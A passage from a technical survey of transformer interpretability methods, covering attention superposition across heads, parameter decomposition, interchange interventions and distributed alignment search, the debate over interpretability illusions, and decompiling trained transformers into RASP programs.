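There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and they don't have to be at right angles, so the two jobs in the earlier example could be separate parts. The training makes the parts meaningful. For every token, a second network predicts how important each part is, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model, so an important part has to stay on, while an unimportant one can be anywhere from off to fully on.

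The model's predictions must stay nearly the same both for random choices of these numbers and for choices an adversary makes to do as much damage as possible. Penalties keep the number of important parts small and discourage parts that are important too often.

The researchers applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token.

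#### How a pair of parts acts across heads

A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of its heads. A rank-one part of it, $u v^\top$, therefore has one reading direction $v$ for the whole layer, while $u$ divides into one slice $u^h$ for each head. The key matrix has parts $u' v'^\top$ of the same form. Leaving out the remainders, the queries and keys of head $h$ are

$$q_i^h = \sum_c u_c^h\,(v_c \cdot x_i) \qquad k_j^h = \sum_{c'} u'^{\,h}_{c'}\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

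The model uses rotary position encoding, so the attention score is $q_i^h \cdot R_{j-i}\, k_j^h$. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of parts:

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\Bigl[\,u_c^h \cdot R_{j-i}\, u'^{\,h}_{c'}\Bigr]\;(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the parts, and they are the same in every head. Only the bracket depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. One pair of parts can therefore raise the score in several heads at once, by different amounts. The layer that the researchers studied most closely had 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which makes 720 pairs.

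A pair has no attention pattern of its own, because the terms add up before the softmax. If a pair adds $s$ to one position's score after scaling, that position's weight grows by a factor of $e^s$ relative to positions the pair doesn't affect, so adding 2 multiplies the relative weight by about 7.4. A researcher can compare a program's predicted pattern directly with a Lorsa unit's pattern, but for a pair has to predict which scores go up.

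#### The previous-token result

The layer has one clear previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the token before. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and the same query part and key part seem responsible in all of them. Both parts are important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%), so the outer factors hardly distinguish between tokens and the score depends mostly on distance. In several heads, the bracket is large for nearby tokens and small or negative for distant ones.

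The researchers then removed the query parts one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing the pair's query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on it. On individual prompts, subtracting only the pair's term from the scores also destroyed the heads' attention to recent tokens.

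These two experiments provide the causal evidence that one pair drives the attention in several heads, and that evidence is strong. The subtraction is the more specific test, because the query part also works with another key part, and removing the query part disrupts the behaviour of both pairs. The other key part responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, and is important on 16% of tokens. Together with the query part, it makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and at long range in one. Neither experiment measures the effect on the model's predictions.

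Two other findings are much weaker. Most query and key parts have some weight in every head, but weight alone doesn't show that a head uses a part, because a query part has no effect in a head if nothing in that head's keys responds to it.

The researchers also compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to. The reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the writing directions about as much or slightly more. This weakly suggests that the heads move different information from the same recent tokens, perhaps because one head is too small to carry it all. The comparison doesn't show what the information is or whether later layers combine it.

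How widely a behaviour is spread across heads also varies. Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and combines with key parts for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is". This happens mostly in one head, a little in a second, and essentially not at all in the others.

### The dispute over confirmed attention superposition

Luger et al. suspect that language models spread some attention units over several heads, but write that they "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". He et al. report that at least a quarter of their units span several heads, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a pair of parts that acts across most of a layer. The three groups have different standards, which may explain why these statements seem to contradict each other.

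Luger and colleagues would count a behaviour as an example if it is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. They exclude the line-breaking heads, which jointly carry out a complex task, because each makes sense alone.

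He and colleagues require less. They treat any readable unit whose output comes from more than one head as evidence of superposition, along with heads that have several jobs or no clear job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* claims that computation is distributed, meaning that several heads take part in one computation. It reserves "superposition" for layers that spread their computations over a smaller number of heads, and notes that computation can be distributed without this.

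Neither of the two leading examples meets the strictest of these standards, because in both cases a researcher could have understood at least part of the behaviour from a single head. The "you" unit draws on two recognisable induction heads, and the previous-token pair has its largest weight in an obvious previous-token head.

The methods also favour units that cross heads, even when the heads merely resemble each other. Suppose two heads compute their queries from the same direction $v$, with weights $u^1 v^\top$ and $u^2 v^\top$. Stacked in the layer's query matrix, they form

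$$\begin{pmatrix} u^1 \\ u^2 \end{pmatrix} v^\top$$

which is a single rank-one matrix. The training penalises the number of important parts, so one part is cheaper than two. The decomposition will tend to return one part across both heads whether they are interchangeable copies or make sense only together. Lorsa has the same tendency on the output side, since two heads that write the same feature after attending to the same place can become one unit.

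A unit that crosses heads is therefore good evidence that heads share work, but it doesn't show how they share it. The heads may be copies of each other, each may do a part that can be understood separately, or they may make sense only together. The number of units doesn't show which of these is true either. He and colleagues chose to give each layer of Pythia-160M about 6,000 units, so finding more units than heads is partly a result of that choice.

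The 2025 paper by He and colleagues and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026) both came out before *HeadVis* (May 2026), so neither responds to it. Luger and colleagues do discuss Lorsa, but their comments are about the design of its units. They agree that a basis of one-dimensional outputs could in principle isolate a behaviour spread across heads, because the heads' contributions still add up to one net direction. They suggest trying these methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a good test, because a working method should separate its three jobs.

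The one-eighth of Lorsa units that come from more than three heads would be a sensible place to look for a confirmed example. A researcher could apply the tests for several heads to the heads that contribute to one of these units. The case would meet the standard that Luger and colleagues set if no head matches a smaller program of its own, a fixed weighted sum of the heads' patterns matches a simple rule on new texts, and removing the heads together destroys the behaviour.

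### Objections to the new units

#### Units with one output direction may be too small

Luger and colleagues object that one-dimensional outputs split behaviours that belong together. Copying is the clearest case. A head that copies whatever it attends to needs an OV circuit of the form

$$W_{OV} = \sum_t u_t v_t^\top$$

with a separate reading and writing direction for each token $t$, as far as the head's dimensions allow. A Lorsa unit or an autoencoder feature has only one writing direction, so it can hold only one term. The induction program has a single *aggregate* step that copies any token, but He and colleagues found separate units for "you", for surnames and for Italian text. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction. A researcher who expected one unit for the step would again find no match.

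Small units are easier to check, and a researcher can group them afterwards. Kissane and colleagues tested a feature for "board is next by induction" on a million tokens and found 68 places where the simple rule applied but the feature did not activate. On inspection, "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them. It would be much harder to test a general copying head this precisely.

An obvious way to group Lorsa units is by shared QK circuit, but He and colleagues found that some of these groups have no clear common meaning. The program provides a better test. If it has one *select* step and one *aggregate* step, the units in a group should follow the same attention rule on new texts and differ only in the token they copy. If their rules differ, the model may have several specialised procedures instead of one general one.

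This reply works less well for the answer-selection head. Luger and colleagues expect the right unit for it to have many dimensions, and no one has a precise rule for putting its pieces back together.

#### The queries and keys remain hard to read

Lorsa simplifies what a unit moves, but each unit's QK circuit still has as many dimensions as an ordinary head's. He et al. acknowledge this, and say that sharing QK circuits between units raises doubts about whether the units can be understood independently. They also say some of the complexity may be real, because an induction unit has to match many pairs of features to recognise that the previous token was X, for any X.

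One argument for Lorsa is that a unit spanning several heads has only one QK circuit to explain. Without Lorsa, the researcher would have to explain each head's attention scores separately, including those used for the heads' other functions.

Luger and colleagues doubt that any sum of heads with one-dimensional queries, keys and outputs could approximate every real head. They think many attention units may need between two and six dimensions, and some may need nearly as many as a whole head. Splitting the weights avoids part of this problem, because the rank-one pairs add up before the softmax and a head can use as many as it needs. But the researcher then has to understand how hundreds of pairs compete to influence the same attention pattern.

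#### A good fit may come from a different mechanism

A replacement layer can match the original layer's output without computing it the same way. In the earlier example of two heads with opposite gains, their stray attention cancelled and left an effective attention of (1, 0). Lorsa could reproduce this with one unit that attends only to the first token. That unit would correctly describe what later layers receive, but not the two blurred heads that produce it. The replacement would fail on texts where the cancellation is imperfect. There, the original layer can give one token a positive weight and the other a negative one, which a single unit with one gain for the feature can't do because its attention weights are never negative.

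If removing a Lorsa unit's output from the model changes a prediction, then the direction of that output matters. But the original layer may have computed that direction with a different attention pattern from the unit's, so this test does not answer the objection.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the same objection to replacement models in general, using an extreme example. One could invent a component for every text in the dataset, choose its weights so that it gives the model's output on that text, and call all the others unimportant. The fit would be perfect, but the components would only be a lookup table. Adversarial training excludes this because the model must still work when the supposedly unimportant components are switched on in any combination. Consistent with this, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number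 available from half to four times the original.

Their own decomposition is also incomplete. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary, which searches for the most damaging combination of unimportant parts, can still disrupt the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

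The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit small interference from parts that the model hardly uses. They leave open how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the combinations of parts that someone might want to remove. A researcher who bases a match on these parts should test the removals that her argument depends on, and check that switching the supposedly irrelevant parts on or off doesn't change the result.

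## Testing the algorithm by intervention

An algorithm predicts both a model's answers and how those answers should change if one of the algorithm's variables is altered partway through. A researcher can test the second prediction without matching any variable to a head, because she can look for the variable anywhere in the model's state.

### One swap by hand

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. The researcher picks a base input, whose answer she will try to change, and a source input, which supplies the new value of $S$.

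| | a | b | c | S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

1. She runs the algorithm on the base but sets $S$ to 7. The predicted answer is 7 + 4 = 11.
2. She runs the model on the source and records the part of its state that she thinks holds $S$.
3. She runs the model on the base, overwrites the same part with the recorded values, and lets the run continue.
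4. She scores the swap 1 if the model answers 11, and 0 otherwise.

This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. If the model still answers 9, the swap had no effect. An answer of 12 suggests that the swapped part carries the final answer, 13 suggests that it carries only $a$, and 7 suggests that it carries only $b$. If the source had been (6, 1, 4), its own answer would also have been 11, so the swap couldn't have distinguished $S$ from the final answer.

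The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. For a set $D$ of pairs with base $x$ and source $x'$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{model's answer after the swap} = \text{algorithm's answer after the swap}\bigr]$$

The score of a swap that has no effect depends on the pairs. If the source were (1, 4, 8), $S$ would again be 5, so the model would give the predicted answer even if the swap had no effect. On a yes/no task, swaps with no effect score 50% if the algorithm predicts a change for half the pairs, and 0% if it predicts a change for every pair.

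The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. An alignment map $\tau$ says which part of the model's state stands for which variable, and which states correspond to which values. Relative to that map, the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the model $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets part of the model's state $I$ to a value $i$,

$$\tau\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\bigr) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

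In words, the requirement is that intervening on the model and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Trained models rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers use IIA to measure how close they come.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, swaps values that are interchangeable under the algorithm. For example, it might replace the base's state for $S$ with the one from (1, 4, 8) and check that the model still outputs 9. An interchange intervention usually tests whether changing a variable changes the answer correctly, while causal scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter under the algorithm.

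### Why the coordinates matter

A swap can fail because the researcher divided up the state in the wrong way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

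$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input, so a researcher might match the first variable to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first variable with the source's should change the answer from "no" to "yes". But $h_1$ from the source is 0.60 and $h_2$ from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "no".

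If she rotates the state back by 20° before the swap, its coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. When she then swaps the first coordinate and rotates the state forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "yes". The algorithm was correct, but the network did not store either variable in a single neuron.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a place in the model, such as the residual stream at one position, and the number of dimensions $k$ that a variable may occupy. Let $R$ be a matrix that rotates the state, and let $P$ keep the first $k$ coordinates and set the others to zero. The state after a swap is

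$$h' = R^\top\bigl[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr]$$

The rotated state keeps the base's values in all coordinates except the first $k$, which come from the source. An algorithm with several variables gets a separate block of coordinates for each, and each block can have its own source. The rest of the model then runs from $h'$. If $y^*$ is the answer that the algorithm predicts, the training loss is

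$$L = -\sum_{(x,\,x')} \log p\bigl(y^* \mid h'\bigr)$$

Training adjusts only $R$, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The network was always right. They compared three algorithms for the task and searched for each one's variables with DAS and with two methods that match variables to neurons. The best scores in the network's first layer were:

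| Variables in the algorithm | DAS (IIA) | Neurons closest to the learned rotation (IIA) | Search over windows of neurons (IIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Whether the left pair is equal | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 46% | 50% |

Guessing scores 50%. All three algorithms give the right answers, but DAS could find the variables of only the first two. Searching neuron by neuron would have missed these variables, because the network spreads each one over many neurons.

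The size of the advantage is less certain. The scores were measured on the same data that trained the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts. The search over neurons tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. Geiger and colleagues also report the same nine scores from this search for their second task, so one set is probably a copying error.

That second task used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached 100% for an algorithm with two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first sentence's differing word implies the second's. Choosing the closest neurons instead gave 51%.

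A perfect score did not show whether the model had computed the relation between the two words or only stored both words. To find out, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation within the part of the state that seemed to hold the relation. They found a smaller part that encoded the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97–98%, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation. The same test on the network that compares pairs gave an IIA of about 50%, which suggests that this network represents equality itself.

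The addition example has the same ambiguity. A model that kept $a$ and $b$ separately and added them later would also answer 11 after the swap. To check, the researcher would search inside the part that holds $S$ for a smaller part whose swap changes only $a$ and gives 13.

### Searching the summed output of an attention layer

DAS doesn't require a researcher to single out a head, so she can apply it to $o_i$, the total that an attention layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$. She picks the position where the result of one of the program's *aggregate* steps should appear, replaces part of $o_i$ with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and lets the later layers run. If two heads cancel each other's stray attention, $o_i$ already includes the effect.

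The swap tests what the layer writes. When DAS finds a single direction, she can also test where the layer reads from. To do this, she splits the layer's output along that direction by position, as with an autoencoder feature, and adds up each position's contribution over all the heads. If the program's *select* step is right, the positions it selects should make the largest contributions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, ran such a search on GPT-2 small with the sentences about "Mary" and "John". Their algorithm has one yes/no variable, which records whether the repeated name came first. They searched the last position of the ninth layer for a single direction that carries this variable. A swap with no effect scores about 0% on this test.

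| Where they searched | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 11% |
| Summed output of the attention layer | 48% |
| Output of any one head | 0% |
| Hidden activations of the MLP | 4% |
| Residual stream after the layer | 69% |

The attention layer clearly supplies much of the variable, but a search for a single head that carries it would have found none. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already identified the two heads whose omission lowered the score most. Together, those two heads scored below 20%, and reaching the full score required all 12 heads.

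A head can contribute to the answer and still score 0%, because IIA counts only swaps that change the answer. A head that supplies a third of the effect needed to change it scores the same as a head that does nothing. Wu and colleagues also searched the next layer for the name that the model is about to write. The strongest name mover scored 0% alone, although earlier tests had shown that it attends to the right name and copies it. Even all the heads in that layer together reached only about 13%. The result for the ninth layer is therefore compatible with each head making an interpretable contribution that adds to the others, and isn't evidence that the heads can be interpreted only as a group.

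The sum's 48% is also lower than the 69% in the residual stream. The previous layer writes some of the same information, and swapping the ninth layer's output leaves that information in place. A researcher who suspects this can also search the residual stream after the layer, or swap the outputs of both layers together.

### A flexible map can do the computation itself

A rotation only changes coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other alignment maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, the test means almost nothing. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map gives an IIA of 100%, provided that five assumptions hold:

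- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most networks of interest come close to meeting these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if the arithmetic is exact.

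The addition example shows why the theorem is plausible. The model's state for (2, 3, 4) differs from its state for every other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can convert that state into a 5 in one coordinate and a 4 in another. The swap changes the 5 to a 7. The map's inverse can then send the combination of 7 and 4 to any state that makes the model answer 11. The map therefore does both additions, and the model only needs to have a different state for each input and be able to produce each answer.

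The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using neural networks that can run in both directions. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the right person. Models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached 100% IIA at every size. These models don't satisfy the last assumption, so the danger extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

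They then followed the largest of these models through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect score at every stage. The score of a linear map rose with the model's performance, as a useful test's score should.

The choice of map can also affect which layers appear to contain a variable. In the network that compares pairs of objects, a rotation finds the two equalities in the first layer but not in the third. With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues got nearly perfect scores in all three layers. The first layer scored above 80% even before training.

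One further experiment suggests a defence, which is to test the map on names that weren't in its training data. The IIA was low when the test sentences used such names, so the successful maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable.

Linear maps can also give misleading results when they have many dimensions to work with. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that were no better than chance at comparing pairs. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The large networks show that a rotation can exploit random structure if there is enough of it, although Geiger and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour from such structure.

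### Swaps that open an unused path

Even a single direction can give a false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

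With a base of 1 and a source of 5, we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The swap therefore changes the base state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the prediction, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit through the swap.

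An MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the ninth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream after that layer, using names and sentence patterns that hadn't appeared in training:

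| What they swapped | Reduction in the score gap between the names | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
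| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the other name on average. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

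They consider the residual stream safer because every earlier layer's contribution to a position passes through it. An attention layer's summed output is in between. It has no large block of dimensions that a later matrix discards, but the rest of the residual stream bypasses it. A researcher who finds a direction there should also swap the layer's whole output and check whether a separate search in the residual stream finds a similar direction.

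Swapping the whole output isn't a decisive check, because its parts can cancel. When two heads write the same variable with opposite signs and cancel completely, swapping one head's contribution changes the answer, but swapping their sum doesn't. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a component could contain two parts that cancel this way, but think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating layers contains such a pair.

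#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that the states of a real network vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit in the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part, which can't affect the output, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder, again from 5 into 1, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the check.

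This example depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes because it has the same remainder after rescaling, so the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this case, since a rotation of the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

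The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about measurement. The swap changed 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They note that the score gap can shrink by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components of this strength would change the answer. Both measures are necessary for a step that several heads share, because the score gap measures how much one component contributes, while IIA measures whether the swap reproduces what the algorithm does.

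Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction in that experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by producing the source's answer, which would fit any algorithm. But this objection doesn't apply to the sentences about names, and none of the objections explains why the search still succeeds after random matrices replace the MLP's weights.

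### How much freedom to allow

A strict alignment map rejects some true accounts of what a model computes, and a flexible one accepts some false ones:

| Allowed map | A good account it can reject | A false account it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| One head per variable | Name order in GPT-2 small, where each head scores 0% and their sum 48% | A head that fits by luck in a large search |
| Rotation | A variable that the model stores non-linearly | A match in a very wide random network |
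| Any invertible map | None, under the theorem's assumptions | A match in a random Pythia model, at 100% |

Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. A linear map is the natural choice when the algorithm's next step is another attention step. Apart from normalisation, the next attention layer reads the residual stream only through matrices, so the model has to store the variable in a form those matrices can read. An MLP can read more complicated encodings, so a linear map may miss a variable that only an MLP uses.

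#### Limiting the map

The number of dimensions matters even for a linear map. Choosing a $k$-dimensional part of a $d$-dimensional state takes $k(d-k)$ free parameters, so choosing one direction in a 768-dimensional state takes 767. In the BERT experiment, the two variables had 256 dimensions each, which gives 196,608 free parameters in total, while the training set had 24,000 examples. The researcher should fix $k$ before the search, starting with the smallest value that could hold the variable, and report how the score changes as $k$ grows. If a yes/no variable needs 200 dimensions, the researcher should explain why.

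#### Random models and wrong algorithms

The researcher should repeat the whole search on a model with the same architecture but random weights, using the same map, data and amount of training. If the trained model scores 90% and the random one 85%, most of the trained model's score is probably due to the map rather than to what the model learned.

She also needs a rival algorithm that gives the same ordinary answers but predicts different results after a swap. For addition, the rival could first compute $T = b + c$ and then $a + T$. With the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (6, 1, 5), swapping $T$ changes it from 7 to 6, so the rival predicts 2 + 6 = 8, while the original algorithm predicted 11 after swapping $S$. She trains a separate map for each algorithm. If both score well on new inputs, the state may hold all three numbers. She can test for this by searching for smaller parts of the state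 that carry one number each.

#### Held-out inputs

The test set needs more than new pairs of familiar inputs. In the task with names, it should contain new names and new sentence patterns, since the non-linear maps failed exactly when the names were new. For addition, the training set could leave out some values of $S$. A map that has learned a list of sums will fail on those values, while one that has learned a general code for the sum may succeed.

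#### Agreement between separate maps

If the model really keeps a variable in one place, searches from different random starting points should find the same place. Let the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two $k$-dimensional parts. Their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_1^\top U_2 \rVert_F^2}{k}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_1^\top U_2$. The overlap is 1 if the parts are identical and about $k/d$ if they are random. Comparing the two full rotations would be misleading, because they can differ in ways that leave these parts unchanged.

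Agreement between maps is stronger evidence when they come from different methods, since two runs of the same method can share a mistake. Makelov and colleagues compared the direction they found with DAS in the residual stream with the direction that most strongly moves the name movers' attention from one name to the other, which they calculated from the attention scores without DAS. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78. The squared cosine was 0.61, compared with about 0.001 for random directions.

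Two maps can overlap little and both be right, because a model may have copies of a variable in several parts that work equally well. To check, the researcher can apply each map to the same held-out pairs. If both maps succeed on new inputs and both fail on a random model, copies are a reasonable explanation. If each map succeeds only on inputs like those used to train it, both fit the data, but she has no evidence that the model uses the variable.

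## Extracting the program, or training a model that can be read

Interventions can only test algorithms that someone has proposed. If a model runs a program nobody has thought of, every candidate fails, and the result looks the same as for a model with no simple program. To avoid this problem, researchers have tried either deriving the program from the trained weights or constraining training so that the model's parts are readable from the start.

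### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Tracr compiles a RASP program into weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, turning the weights of ordinarily trained models into programs.

The programs start with two variables, `token` and `pos`, each a row of 0s with a single 1 marking the token or position. *Select* compares a query variable $u$ with a key variable $v$ through a matrix $M$, and returns a score $u_i^\top M v_j$ instead of a yes or no. *Aggregate* adds up one or more sets of scores, applies a softmax, and averages values with the resulting weights. Other operations stand in for the MLPs and convert variables into scores for the next token.

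The translation uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, it is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the two starting variables and $E$ and $P$ are the model's embedding matrices. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, a head's attention score (before scaling) splits into four terms:

$$x_i^\top W x_j = t_i^\top (E^\top W E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top W P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top W E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top W P)\, p_j$$

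Each term becomes one *select*. The rows and columns of its matrix stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read the matrix. The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. The same procedure applies to later layers, using all the variables from earlier layers.

If the normalisation steps are linear, the program computes exactly what the model does, but it is too long to read. Every head copies every existing variable. With four heads per layer and MLPs split by input, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A one-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model for the same task becomes 16,201,616 lines.

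Huang and colleagues therefore cut the program down:

1. They put a gate on each connection and train the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original's. A closed connection passes on a constant, which they also train. They begin with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then move to single paths and single query-key pairs, so they never have to write out the full program.
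2. They replace each normalisation step with a fixed linear operation.
3. They try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with standard operations from a library, such as "key equals query".

They consider a program successful if it makes the same predictions as the model at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. Both models for the most frequent character yielded the same three-line program. One attention operation measures how often each token occurs, and the program uses those frequencies directly as the scores.

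### An extracted program and its heads

In another task, the model reads a list without repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and copies it after a separator. The extracted program, slightly simplified, is:

```
s1     = select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q-1)
a1     = aggregate(s1, token)
s2     = select(k=a1, q=token, k == q)
a2     = aggregate(s2, token)
logits = project(a2)
output = softmax(logits + bias)
```

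Suppose the model has just written 23. In the original list, the previous token at the position of 6 (`a1`) is 23, which matches the current token, so the model copies 6. Special rules for the separator start the copy, and the bias favours the end marker when nothing is left to copy. The first four lines are the induction program, which earlier theoretical work had proposed as the way transformers do this task. The method recovered it automatically from the weights, although its library contained both of the comparisons it needed.

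The model has two layers with one head each, and each pair of *select* and *aggregate* lines describes one head. The heads and steps match one to one, but the architecture allowed little else, because neither layer had a second head that could compute part of a step.

In models with more heads, each *aggregate* still belongs to one head. A head that carries two variables becomes two *aggregate* lines with the same attention pattern, and two heads that share a step remain separate lines until a later line combines them. The method would write the earlier pair of heads with gains of 2 and −1 as something like `2*a1 - a2`. It wouldn't join them into one attention unit, but a researcher could read the gains from that expression and add the patterns herself.

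The same program can also come from different parts of a model. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent character, changing only the random seed. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten models, but all ten gave the same program.

However, a short program doesn't show that the other heads were idle. The gates are meant to keep a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce the predictions. If two heads can each do a step well enough alone, the pruning can remove one, so copies and backups tend to disappear from the program.

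### How often a short program came out

The models had one to four layers, one to four heads per layer, and 16 to 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longest inputs.

| | Tasks | Best model works on long inputs | Of those, successfully decompiled | Successfully decompiled among the rest |
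|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The five formal-language models that worked on long inputs but didn't decompile all depended on normalisation that a linear operation couldn't replace. The three algorithmic tasks where no model worked on long inputs were parity, binary addition, and copying with repeats.

Huang and colleagues think that models that fail on longer inputs don't run a short program. But their method requires the program to match the model on long inputs too, where a failing model's answers may be erratic. To check whether this mattered, they took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and decompiled them using only the shorter inputs. Three yielded a program that matched. For the other three, replacing the normalisation still destroyed nearly all agreement with the model. So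 the long inputs explain some of the failed decompilations, but other models seem to use complicated mechanisms even where their answers are right.

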